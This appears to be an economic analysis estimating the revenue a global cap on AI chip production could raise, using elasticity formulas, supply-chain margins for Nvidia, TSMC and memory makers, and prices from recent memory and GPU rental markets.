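# How much revenue a global cap on AI chips could raise, and what it would have to pay for

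## What a cap does to the price of AI chips, and which profits count as rent

AI accelerators are chips built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of them, so several researchers who fear that AI will escape human control want governments to control the supply. Governments could do this with a cap, a binding limit on how many accelerators, or how much computing power, manufacturers may produce in a year. With fewer chips on sale, each would sell for more, and governments could try to collect part of the increase. How much could a global cap raise, and would that cover the cap's own costs, chiefly verification and compensation for those who lose money because of it?

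No global cap on AI chips exists, and in late 2026 none looks close. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown of frontier AI on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China, and that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may be out of reach. Any revenue figure therefore depends on assumptions about the date, the size of the cut, and the baseline, meaning the quantity and revenue without the cap.

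An AI accelerator passes through several companies before it is used. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the processors to other companies' designs, and its packaging process joins processor and memory in nearly every major accelerator. Nvidia is the largest designer. Its chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by the research group Epoch AI's count, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The buyers are mostly cloud companies. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their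 computing power and sell access to their models. Google occupies several of these positions at once, so a TPU, the AI chip it designs, may never have a market price if Google keeps it for its own data centers.

### Existing margin and scarcity rent

Economic rent is income above what sellers need to keep supplying a good, after allowing for a normal return on research and capital. Income from AI chips is rent if the chips would still be supplied without it, so a government can tax it away without reducing supply. If the government takes more than the rent, supply eventually shrinks.

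Suppose, using invented numbers, that manufacturers sell a million accelerators a year at $30,000 each, and that each costs $10,000 to make. The existing margin, which is the profit that sellers along the chain earn before any cap, is $20,000 a chip, or $20 billion a year, before the cost of research and factories. If research and factories cost $8 billion a year, including a normal return, the other $12 billion is economic rent.

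If a cap halves output and the price doubles to $60,000, buyers pay $30,000 more for each of the remaining half-million chips. That additional $15 billion is scarcity rent, the extra income that a cap creates by raising the price.

The sellers' total margin rises by only $5 billion, from $20 billion to $25 billion. They gain $15 billion in scarcity rent but lose the old $20,000 margin on the half a million chips they no longer make, which is $10 billion. The $8 billion they need for research and factories stays about the same, because a chip design costs the same however many chips are sold. If a government collected all the scarcity rent, the sellers would keep $10 billion, half their former margin and $2 billion more than they need. If their fixed costs were above $10 billion, they would fall short, and the next generation of chips would suffer. A government therefore can't always take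 all the scarcity rent without doing harm, even though the cap created it. The capturable rent, the part of all these rents that a levy or auction could collect in practice, has to be worked out separately.

In reality nobody knows the equivalent of that $8 billion with much precision, and high profits are a poor guide to it. This is partly because a new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and requires a large investment. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona alone. The bigger reason is risk. In the memory industry, according to CNAS, high prices draw in investment, the new plants open after demand has cooled, and prices collapse. Over 20 significant producers competed in the 1990s, and this cycle bankrupted one after another until three main companies remained. Memory makers were losing money as recently as 2023 and 2024. Companies that build memory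 plants count on profits in good years to cover losses in bad ones, so a tax authority that looked only at the good years would mistake some of those profits for rent. The surviving companies' accounts also overstate the industry's returns, because they leave out the money investors lost in the companies that failed.

A cap weakens this defense of high profits in one respect. A high price normally helps finance new factories, but under a binding cap extra factories would stand idle, so governments would have little reason to reward companies for expanding. They would still need to leave companies enough for upkeep and new designs. Companies that had already built for growth would have a separate grievance, which should be dealt with through compensation.

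CNAS judges that AI chip production in 2026 is already "effectively capped" by how much a few cautious companies invested in earlier years, so some of today's profit comes from a shortage. That profit still belongs to the existing margin, because no government limit created it and it should shrink as new plants open. A legal cap would prolong the shortage even after factories could meet demand.

### From a cap to a price

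How much a cap raises the price depends on how readily buyers give up chips. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number ε. It is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If ε is 0.5, for example, a one percent price rise reduces purchases by half a percent.

If elasticity is the same at every price, the quantity that buyers want is proportional to the price raised to the power −ε. Let q stand for capped output as a share of the baseline. Then q = (new price ÷ old price)^(−ε), and solving for the price gives

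new price ÷ old price = q^(−1/ε)

If a cap halves output (q = 0.5) and the elasticity is 1, the price ratio is 0.5^(−1) = 2. The price doubles, as in the example above, and buyers spend the same total on half as many chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same cap would quadruple the price and double total spending. With an elasticity of 2, the price would rise by only 41 percent, and total spending would fall by 29 percent. The elasticity matters more than any other number in the calculation, and nobody can read it off a company's accounts.

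The formula relies on assumptions that would hold less well under a real cap. Constant elasticity is a fair approximation for a modest cut but doubtful for a deep one, because the price it predicts approaches infinity as q approaches zero, while every buyer has a finite budget.

It also assumes that the old price was a clearing price, one at which buyers want exactly the quantity on sale. The chip market of 2026 does not appear to meet that condition. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive put demand for its advanced processes at roughly three times output, and CNAS reports that the company reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even where they pay less. If demand really were three times output and its elasticity were 1, the clearing price would already be three times the actual price, before any cap. That figure may overstate demand, since customers double-booked their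 orders in the shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, and demand proved smaller than it had seemed. Still, the assumption fairly clearly leads to an underestimate of revenue, because where suppliers ration chips below the clearing price, an auction of permits could raise money even without a cut in supply.

Older chips would limit the price increase somewhat, because a buyer who cannot get a new accelerator can rent one that is already running. The effect would be small at first. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's figures, which implies that around 70 percent of capacity at any moment is less than a year old.

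Some of the price increase under a cap would cover the cost of compliance, so it would not be rent that a treasury could collect. Factories and data centers would have to register, admit inspectors and keep records. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about one such scheme, guesses that rules of this kind would add "a few percent" to chip prices.

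### A cut, a freeze and slower growth

A cap can mean at least three policies, which have very different effects on price. Governments could cut production below today's level, freeze it at that level, or let it grow more slowly than it otherwise would. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, takes the third course and recommends a verified deal between the United States and China. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary, nations in the scenario use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year.

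A freeze on output would have little effect in its first month, but the effect would grow because q is capped output as a share of the baseline, and the baseline keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continued, output frozen at today's level would be 40 percent of the baseline after one year and 16 percent after two. The table shows the formula's results for each kind of cap, assuming baseline growth of 2.5-fold a year and an elasticity of 1. Each cell gives q, followed by the price as a multiple of what it would have been in the same year without a cap.

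| Years after the start | Cut to half, then held | Freeze | One doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50; 2.0× | 1.00; 1.0× | 1.00; 1.0× |
| 1 | 0.20; 5.0× | 0.40; 2.5× | 0.80; 1.3× |
| 2 | 0.08; 12.5× | 0.16; 6.3× | 0.64; 1.6× |
| 3 | 0.03; 31× | 0.06; 16× | 0.51; 2.0× |

After one year, the freeze is a tighter limit than an immediate halving was on its first day, while the slower-growth cap takes three years to become that tight. The lower rows of the first two columns are well outside the range where constant elasticity is reliable, so they show a direction more than a forecast. The multiples are relative to what the price would be in the same year without a cap, not to today's price. Without a cap, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that rate, a freeze would bring the price of a unit of computing power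 to about 1.75 times today's level after one year and a little over five times after three.

How restrictive the cap is also depends on what inspectors count. The growth rate of 2.5 refers to computing power. If the cap limited the number of chips instead, designers could make each chip more powerful, and the cap would be less restrictive than the table suggests.

### Levies, auctions and the existing drafts

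Two instruments could collect scarcity rent for the public. A levy is a charge on each accelerator, or on the profit from it, that the seller or buyer pays to a public body. In a quota auction, the public body sells a fixed number of permits to make or buy accelerators, and bidding sets the price of a permit. In the example above, where a cap lifts the price from $30,000 to $60,000, a levy of $30,000 a chip would collect the entire scarcity rent. Officials would have to know that figure in advance, because sellers keep part of the rent if the levy is too low, and production falls below the cap if it is too high. A well-run auction should also raise about $30,000 a chip, without anyone having to know the figure beforehand. In principle the buyer pays $60,000 with either instrument or with neither, because the limited quantity sets the price and the levy or permit only changes who receives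 the money.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) discuss both excise taxes on particular AI activities and taxes on rent. One of their three reasons for taxing AI is that the revenue could pay for overseeing AI. They also warn that measurement could be difficult and that activity could move to untaxed jurisdictions. A global cap would reduce the second problem, if governments could agree on one.

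The draft agreements that deal with chip production were written for safety and say little about revenue. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency to track every new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory and processor to its installation in a declared facility. Production would stop at any plant the agency could not monitor but could continue elsewhere, and the article on production sets no quota. Member states would fund the agency's regular budget on a scale adapted from the United Nations' own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar rules for chips, with a ban on all new AI chips if monitoring fails. The members of an executive council, at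 first only the United States and China, would fund the work.

Both drafts also forbid large training runs. A company that may no longer train a frontier model needs fewer accelerators, so demand would fall along with supply. The price might then rise much less than the formula implies, which would reduce the revenue from a cap. A complete ban on production would raise no revenue from new chips.

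Other work comes closer to a numerical limit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections of fabrication plants as a way to check that they don't exceed a maximum number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 plants. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, includes halting production at plants that inspectors cannot track and, in the worst case, halting all new production. These enforcement proposals include no charge on the chips that remain legal. The exception is *AI 2040*, which, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, uses the proceeds of tradable limits on computing power to fund a citizens' dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also lists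 state-issued permits for computing power among the policies that economists and others have proposed for sharing the gains from AI.

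## Company accounts: the profits already in the supply chain

The companies that make AI chips already earn a great deal of economic rent without a cap. Their quarterly accounts contain two useful measures of profit. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, such as wafers, memory and assembly. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting research, sales and administration, but before interest and tax. Operating profit is the better starting point for estimating rent, since a chip company has to keep paying for research.

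### The latest quarterly results

| Company | Quarter ended | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| TSMC | September 30, 2026 | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% |
| SK Hynix | September 30, 2026 | $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |

Nvidia earned $107.6 billion, or 93 percent of its revenue, from data centers. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. Operating expenses added only $9.2 billion. Operating profit was more than double the previous year's $36 billion.

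TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 41 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). Its gross margin was 66.4 percent, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. That was 1.3 points lower than in the second quarter, when revenue was $40.2 billion (TSMC, 2026). *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes the dip to the company's newest manufacturing process, which is still ramping up. TSMC's operating margin rose eight points over the year, from 50.6 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025).

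The memory chip maker SK Hynix made a third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Revenue had grown 328 percent in a year and operating profit 632 percent, which implies that the operating margin rose from about 47 percent to 80 percent.

TSMC could probably charge more than it does. Its chairman said in October that demand still far exceeded supply, yet S&P Global (2026) found that its average wafer prices in the second quarter were below what analysts had expected. When TSMC holds its prices down during a shortage, its customers keep the difference, and Nvidia is one of the largest. A high margin at Nvidia is therefore partly a result of TSMC charging less than it could, so a single company's accounts are a poor guide to where in the supply chain the shortage is.

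Profits from AI chips are harder to isolate in the other companies' accounts. Samsung and Micron make HBM, but they also sell ordinary memory, and Samsung sells phones and televisions too. AMD sells accelerators alongside processors for PCs and servers. Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, has large software and networking businesses. Company-wide margins for these four would mostly reflect their other products, so the estimates below use the size of the whole HBM market for the HBM makers and treat the other chip designers as a group.

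The benefit of the TPUs that Google keeps for itself shows up as lower costs in its cloud and advertising businesses. Those chips are too numerous to ignore. The market research firm TrendForce expects Google to account for 31 percent of HBM demand in 2027, up from 22 percent, and Nvidia to account for 42 percent (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Huawei publishes no separate profit for its AI chips, and Nvidia's margins are little help in estimating Huawei's because Huawei sells mainly in China, where Nvidia now does very little data-center business.

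### What memory, wafers and packaging cost

TrendForce puts the average price of HBM at $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and expects it to reach $3.70 in 2027. It expects the price of HBM4, the newest generation, to rise from at least $2.05 to between $3 and $5.50. Memory makers quote these prices per gigabit, but chip designers describe an accelerator's memory in gigabytes, each of which is eight gigabits.

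Other reports point to roughly the same level for 2027:

- Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cites a Korean newspaper's projection that a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 will rise from $600 to $1,300, or about $4.50 per gigabit.
- Samsung has asked major customers for about $4, against about $1.50 for the previous generation, HBM3E, according to 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026).
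- The investment bank Cantor heard at an August trade show that SK Hynix had settled on $4 for Nvidia, $4.50 for Broadcom and $5 for AMD, as 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, reported.

None of these figures comes from a signed contract. SK Hynix has confirmed only that it has agreed prices and volumes for 2027 with its main customers. But the differences between customers in Cantor's figures are plausible, since the largest buyer would normally get the lowest price.

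A small part of the rise in the average price comes from customers buying more HBM4, which costs more than HBM3E and is due to grow from 31 to 51 percent of shipments. If HBM4 stayed at $2.05 and HBM3E at $1.50, the new mix would lift the average only from $1.67 to $1.78. Nearly all of the remaining increase, about $1.90 per gigabit, has to come from higher prices for each product. Not all of that is profit, since Han (2026) reports in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that HBM4 is also more expensive to make. But manufacturing cost cannot explain why the same 36-gigabyte stack costs more than twice as much a year later.

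TSMC negotiates wafer and packaging prices privately, so any figure for them is an estimate. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors of the largest size that current lithography machines can print. If the wafer costs $30,000 and 40 of the processors work, each working processor costs $750. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, uses two, which together cost $1,500. Adding $2,500 for packaging, testing and failed assemblies brings TSMC's charge to $4,000 per accelerator. All of these inputs are assumptions, but even if TSMC charged twice as much, the results below would change little because the accelerator sells for far more.

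### The profit on one accelerator

Adding up the revenues of Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix would count some money more than once. When a cloud company pays Nvidia for an accelerator, Nvidia uses part of the payment to buy memory from SK Hynix and processors from TSMC, so that part appears in both Nvidia's revenue and its suppliers'. Profits along the chain can be added together because each company subtracts what it paid its suppliers before reporting a profit.

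The first number needed is a selling price. Nvidia does not publish one, but its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026) gives enough information to estimate it. Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, said that Nvidia earns about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of data-center capacity with its Rubin generation, compared with $25 billion with the previous generation, Blackwell. She also described a site for OpenAI with an initial 4.25 gigawatts and about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs. At $40 billion a gigawatt, the equipment there would bring in $170 billion, or about $113,000 per accelerator. This price includes each accelerator's share of the rack's central processors and networking gear, assuming the customer buys all of it from Nvidia.

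A second method gives a lower figure of about $50,000 per GPU. Cantor's contacts spoke of Nvidia shipping about 15 million GPUs, apparently in one year, and Nvidia's forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in fiscal 2028, the year ending in January 2028. But Nvidia has sometimes counted each of the two processors in an accelerator as a separate GPU. If the 15 million were counted that way, a complete accelerator would bring in about $100,000, which is close to the $113,000 used in the table below. The estimates of HBM sales further down also allow for a price of $50,000.

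A Rubin accelerator carries eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM4. They cost $4,800 at the 2026 price of $600 a stack and $10,400 at the projected 2027 price of $1,300. The table uses an assumed operating margin of 60 percent on the 2026 price to estimate the memory makers' own costs. That is lower than SK Hynix's overall margin of 80 percent because HBM is currently less profitable than ordinary memory. The company expects its new contracts to narrow the gap (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*).

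| Per accelerator, with its share of the rack | 2026 memory price | 2027 memory price, Nvidia's price unchanged | 2027 memory price, Nvidia's price up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $113,000 | $113,000 | $124,000 |
| Nvidia's operating profit | $75,500 | $69,900 | $80,900 |
| HBM makers' operating profit | $2,900 | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| TSMC's operating profit | $2,300 | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| Total | $80,700 | $80,700 | $91,700 |

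In the first column, the three layers' profits add up to about 71 percent of what the buyer pays, and Nvidia earns more than nine-tenths of that profit. Adding revenues instead of profits would give $121,800, which is more than the buyer spent. The true total profit is somewhat higher because the table leaves out the companies that supply circuit boards, ordinary memory, cooling and assembly. Together with TSMC, these companies account for most of the remaining cost.

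In the second column, higher memory prices move $5,600 from Nvidia to the memory makers and leave the total unchanged. The total rises only in the third column, where Nvidia passes the cost on to the buyer.

### How much of the suppliers' profit comes from accelerators

Most of the $62.8 billion that SK Hynix made in one quarter did not come from HBM. In the example above, HBM accounts for about 4 percent of what Nvidia's customers pay at 2026 prices, or about 10 percent if the accelerator sells for only $50,000. If those shares hold across Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-center revenue, it bought $5 billion to $10 billion of HBM in the quarter. This estimate is approximate, partly because most of what Nvidia sold that quarter was Blackwell rather than Rubin. If Nvidia bought about half of all HBM in 2026, the three makers together sold $10 billion to $20 billion of it that quarter.

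SK Hynix had revenue of $79 billion. HBM would have been at most about a quarter of that, even if the company had made every stack in the world. The rest came from ordinary memory and storage, much of it for servers.

Accelerators do contribute to those other profits indirectly. HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory, so shifting wafers to HBM makes ordinary memory scarcer and more expensive. Phone and laptop buyers pay some of the resulting profit. A levy on accelerators could not collect it, and the totals below leave it out.

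Accelerators and the chips sold with them brought in at most 68 percent of TSMC's revenue, or about $32 billion. That is the total for high-performance computing, which also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers, and networking chips. Nvidia's entire cost of sales was about $29 billion, which also covered memory, boards and assembly. If TSMC received between a quarter and a half of that, Nvidia alone provided 16 to 31 percent of TSMC's revenue. With Google, Amazon, AMD and others included, accelerators and the chips sold with them probably account for between a quarter and a half of TSMC's business. If this work is about as profitable as the rest, TSMC made a profit of $7 billion to $14 billion from it in the quarter.

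### From operating profit to rent

Operating profit already excludes current research spending. Rent is what remains after also subtracting a normal return on the money investors have tied up in the business and an allowance for risk. Neither appears in company accounts, so each has to be assumed. The figures in this part are before tax and are third-quarter 2026 amounts multiplied by four. They describe a market without a cap.

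Nvidia's data-center business earns about $288 billion a year at this rate, if it is as profitable as the rest of the company. Nvidia owns few factories, so its capital is small relative to its profit. A 10 percent return on an assumed $200 billion of capital would be $20 billion, leaving about $270 billion. A more cautious estimate would allow a 15 percent return and set aside a year of operating expenses, about $37 billion, in case a generation of chips fails. That would leave about $220 billion.

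**TSMC.** Capital matters more for TSMC, which plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone and also needs a return on its earlier plants. Subtracting a 10 to 15 percent return on $200 billion of capital leaves $80 billion to $90 billion of its $110 billion annual operating profit. Between a quarter and a half of that, or $20 billion to $45 billion, comes from accelerators.

**HBM makers'** sales of $40 billion to $80 billion a year yield $24 billion to $48 billion at a 60 percent margin. The memory industry's history of losses justifies a large deduction, though its size is a matter of judgment. Deducting half of the lower figure and a sixth of the higher one leaves $12 billion to $40 billion.

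**Other chip designers.** Nvidia's rivals provide up to 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If they earned as much as Nvidia per unit of capacity, they would make about $190 billion a year. They almost certainly earn less, and much of Google's gain is money it saves by not buying from Nvidia. The low estimate counts none of the $190 billion, and the high estimate counts about half, or $100 billion.

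| Existing rent, annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $220 billion | $270 billion |
| TSMC | $20 billion | $45 billion |
| HBM makers | $12 billion | $40 billion |
| Other designers | $0 | $100 billion |
| Total | about $250 billion | about $455 billion |

Nvidia accounts for at least 59 percent of the total in either case, and its figure is the most reliable because it comes mostly from published accounts. The largest uncertainty comes from chips that never have a market price. A tax authority would have the same problem when deciding the value of a TPU that Google keeps for its own use.

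Governments already collect some of this money. Nvidia expects to pay 16 to 18 percent of its profit in tax this year, or roughly $50 billion a year on its data-center business. If companies could deduct a new levy from their taxable profit, those tax receipts would fall, so governments together would gain less than the levy raised.

The total also goes out of date quickly. The same method would have given less than half as much using Nvidia's accounts from a year earlier. In November Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. If that forecast is right and operating expenses rise by half, Nvidia's operating profit that year will be about $480 billion, compared with $310 billion at the latest quarter's rate. An estimate of what a cap could raise in 2028 therefore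 can't simply use 2026 profits as its baseline.

### Profit is moving to the memory makers

Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent for the quarter ending in January 2027, about three points lower than in the quarter before, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Kress warned of this in August and blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory," which she said were worse than the company had expected and would worsen further in 2027. Nvidia expects its margin to recover slightly in fiscal 2028, to 72 to 73 percent, once its own price increases take effect.

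The worked example is consistent with that explanation. The projected rise in HBM prices would add $5,600 to the cost of each accelerator, or 5 percent of a $113,000 selling price. If nothing else changed, Nvidia's gross margin would fall by five percentage points. Nvidia expects a smaller fall, perhaps because it bought some of its memory before prices rose and can pass on part of the increase to customers.

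Nvidia could earn more on each chip even with a lower margin. To bring its gross margin back up to 72.5 percent in the example, it would have to raise its price by about 10 percent, which would increase its gross profit per accelerator from $84,500 to about $90,000. Increases of this size appear to be under way. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have been told of AI server price increases above 15 percent in some cases, tied to memory costs. On Nvidia's forecasts, its total gross profit would rise from about $313 billion in fiscal 2027 to about $537 billion in fiscal 2028. Memory makers are gaining a larger share of the supply chain's growing profits, which buyers are funding through higher prices.

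Nvidia's purchase commitments are further evidence of the memory makers' bargaining power. Sean, citing Nvidia's commentary, reports that they rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases. The increase alone is almost four times Nvidia's cost of goods sold that quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia is promising years of purchases to secure its supply, although a buyer with 42 percent of a market would normally expect suppliers to compete for its orders. SK Hynix now asks for deposits in its long-term contracts.

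These commitments may also benefit Nvidia. Google and AMD cannot buy the memory it has reserved, and a fixed price would protect Nvidia if memory prices rose further. How much of the future rent Nvidia has given away depends on the price terms, which neither side has published. The contracts could also lead to claims for compensation if a cap left Nvidia with memory it could not use.

Nvidia pays most of its tax in the United States, while SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. A tax on Nvidia's profit would miss whatever profit moved to South Korea, and a tax on all three companies would require the two governments to agree on how to divide the proceeds. A charge on each accelerator, or an auction of permits, would avoid part of this difficulty because it would raise the same amount however the companies divided the profit.

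### How a cap could reverse the pattern

Company accounts record what buyers paid for the chips that companies managed to make, but they contain no direct evidence of what buyers would have paid for half as many. Comparing one year with the next does not reveal the price elasticity of demand either. Nvidia is selling more chips at higher prices than a year ago because demand has grown, and a simple comparison of price and quantity would wrongly suggest that higher prices make customers buy more.

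On Nvidia's August call, Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling next year," but that Nvidia expected to grow by about 70 percent because it could not get enough supplies. If this means that customers wanted to spend twice as much as the year before, demand at current prices exceeded supply by about 18 percent. With an elasticity of 1, an 18 percent price increase would have balanced the two. TSMC claimed a much larger gap, with demand at three times its output. Customers have a reason to exaggerate to both companies, since those who ask for more may receive more, and neither figure shows how customers would respond to a much larger price increase.

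A cap would also change which companies hold the bargaining power. Memory is currently the tightest constraint. TrendForce expects the two Korean makers' capacity for stacking memory to grow by about 42 percent by the end of 2027, while capacity for packaging it with processors grows by about 83 percent. If governments cut accelerator output by half, HBM makers would have far more capacity than they could use. They would compete for the remaining orders, and the $5,600 they stand to gain on each accelerator could go back to Nvidia, or to a treasury auctioning permits.

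The memory makers might lose even more on their other products. Each gigabit of HBM they stopped making would free enough wafers for three or four gigabits of ordinary memory. Once they had converted their production lines, the extra supply would push down the price of ordinary memory, which now earns SK Hynix most of its profit. SK Hynix, which has the highest margin in the table of quarterly results, could therefore be among the biggest losers from a cap, even if the price of accelerators doubled.

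## Prices in past shortages

Past shortages give some idea of how far a cap would raise prices, because buyers had to compete for less than they wanted. Given the size of a shortage and the price increase that followed, rearranging the earlier price formula gives the elasticity:

ε = −ln(q) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q is the quantity supplied as a share of what buyers would have bought at the old price. If supply fell 20 percent short (q = 0.8) and the price rose 50 percent, the elasticity would be 0.223 ÷ 0.405, or about 0.55.

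Prices are fairly easy to find, but the shortfall is much harder to measure because nobody can observe how much buyers would have bought at a price sellers no longer offer.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

DRAM is the working memory in computers, phones and servers. "Ordinary DRAM" here means all DRAM except HBM. Large customers buy most ordinary DRAM at contract prices, which they usually renegotiate every quarter. According to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), cloud companies began ordering large amounts of memory in late 2025 for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, and manufacturers could not meet the demand.

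| Quarter | Forecast rise in ordinary DRAM contract prices | DRAM industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | about $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | about $155 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | |

All four price forecasts are TrendForce's. The first three come from *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). The fourth comes from Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), which also gives third-quarter industry revenue and its growth from the second quarter. First-quarter industry revenue is Samsung's $37.3 billion divided by its market share, which TrendForce put at 38.5 percent.

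Multiplying the midpoints of the forecasts (1.925 × 1.605 × 1.155) gives a 3.6-fold price increase between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Revenue also rose 3.6-fold, so output must have changed little. It probably grew by 5 to 10 percent, because the average price of all DRAM, including HBM, rose a little less than the price of ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix puts the market's growth for all of 2026 at about 25 percent. This is compatible with growth of 5 to 10 percent over the shorter period, because the annual comparison includes growth during 2025 and SK Hynix expects to ship about 25 percent more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third.

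The elasticity of demand for DRAM depends on how much buyers would have bought at the old price. The price rose 3.6-fold (ln 3.6 = 1.28). If buyers would have bought 50 percent more than actual output, the elasticity would be 0.405 ÷ 1.28, or 0.32. If they would have bought twice actual output, it would be 0.693 ÷ 1.28, or 0.54. An elasticity of 1 would mean they wanted 3.6 times actual output, which seems too high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) projects that the major cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98 percent in 2026, and part of that increase is the higher price of memory itself. An elasticity of about 0.5 or less fits ordinary DRAM best.

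This figure is an average across very different buyers. TrendForce's July forecast described PC and smartphone customers as reaching the limit of what they could afford, and *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reported that smartphone production was still shrinking in the fourth quarter. Cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure their supply, according to Evertiq (2026). Phone and PC makers therefore accounted for much of the reduction in purchases. Accelerators have no comparable group of price-sensitive buyers, which is a reason to expect a shortage of the same size to raise their prices more.

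HBM contract prices fell in 2026 while ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply, GMT8Press reported from TrendForce's research. The two products have different pricing cycles, and by May ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). TrendForce does not expect HBM prices to rise until 2027, when it forecasts that the average will go from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit.

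On SK Hynix's October earnings call, managers said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Counting orders still under negotiation, the company had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM capacity through 2029. If customers wanted twice the supply at the 2026 price, and the 2027 price makes demand equal supply, the elasticity is 0.693 ÷ 0.796, or 0.87.

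That second condition is doubtful. SK Hynix had already agreed 2027 prices with its main customers when it made the statement, so those customers may want twice the supply even at the new price. In that case, $3.70 is still below the clearing price, and the calculation cannot give an elasticity. SK Hynix was also speaking to investors, so it had an incentive to make demand sound strong.

### What it costs to rent a GPU

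Rental prices are more relevant because they are prices for accelerators themselves. The longest public series covers Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps arrange rentals. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of rental prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, combined with a survey of contracts. The firm tracks the price of one-year contracts separately.

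| H100, per hour | Composite index | One-year contract, middle of range |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 |
| Q4 2024 | $3.91 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $1.73 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 |

Price indices show different levels but similar changes. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that Silicon Data's H100 index fell 23 percent between September 2024 and June 2025, from $3.06 to $2.36. SemiAnalysis' composite index fell 25 percent over roughly the same period.

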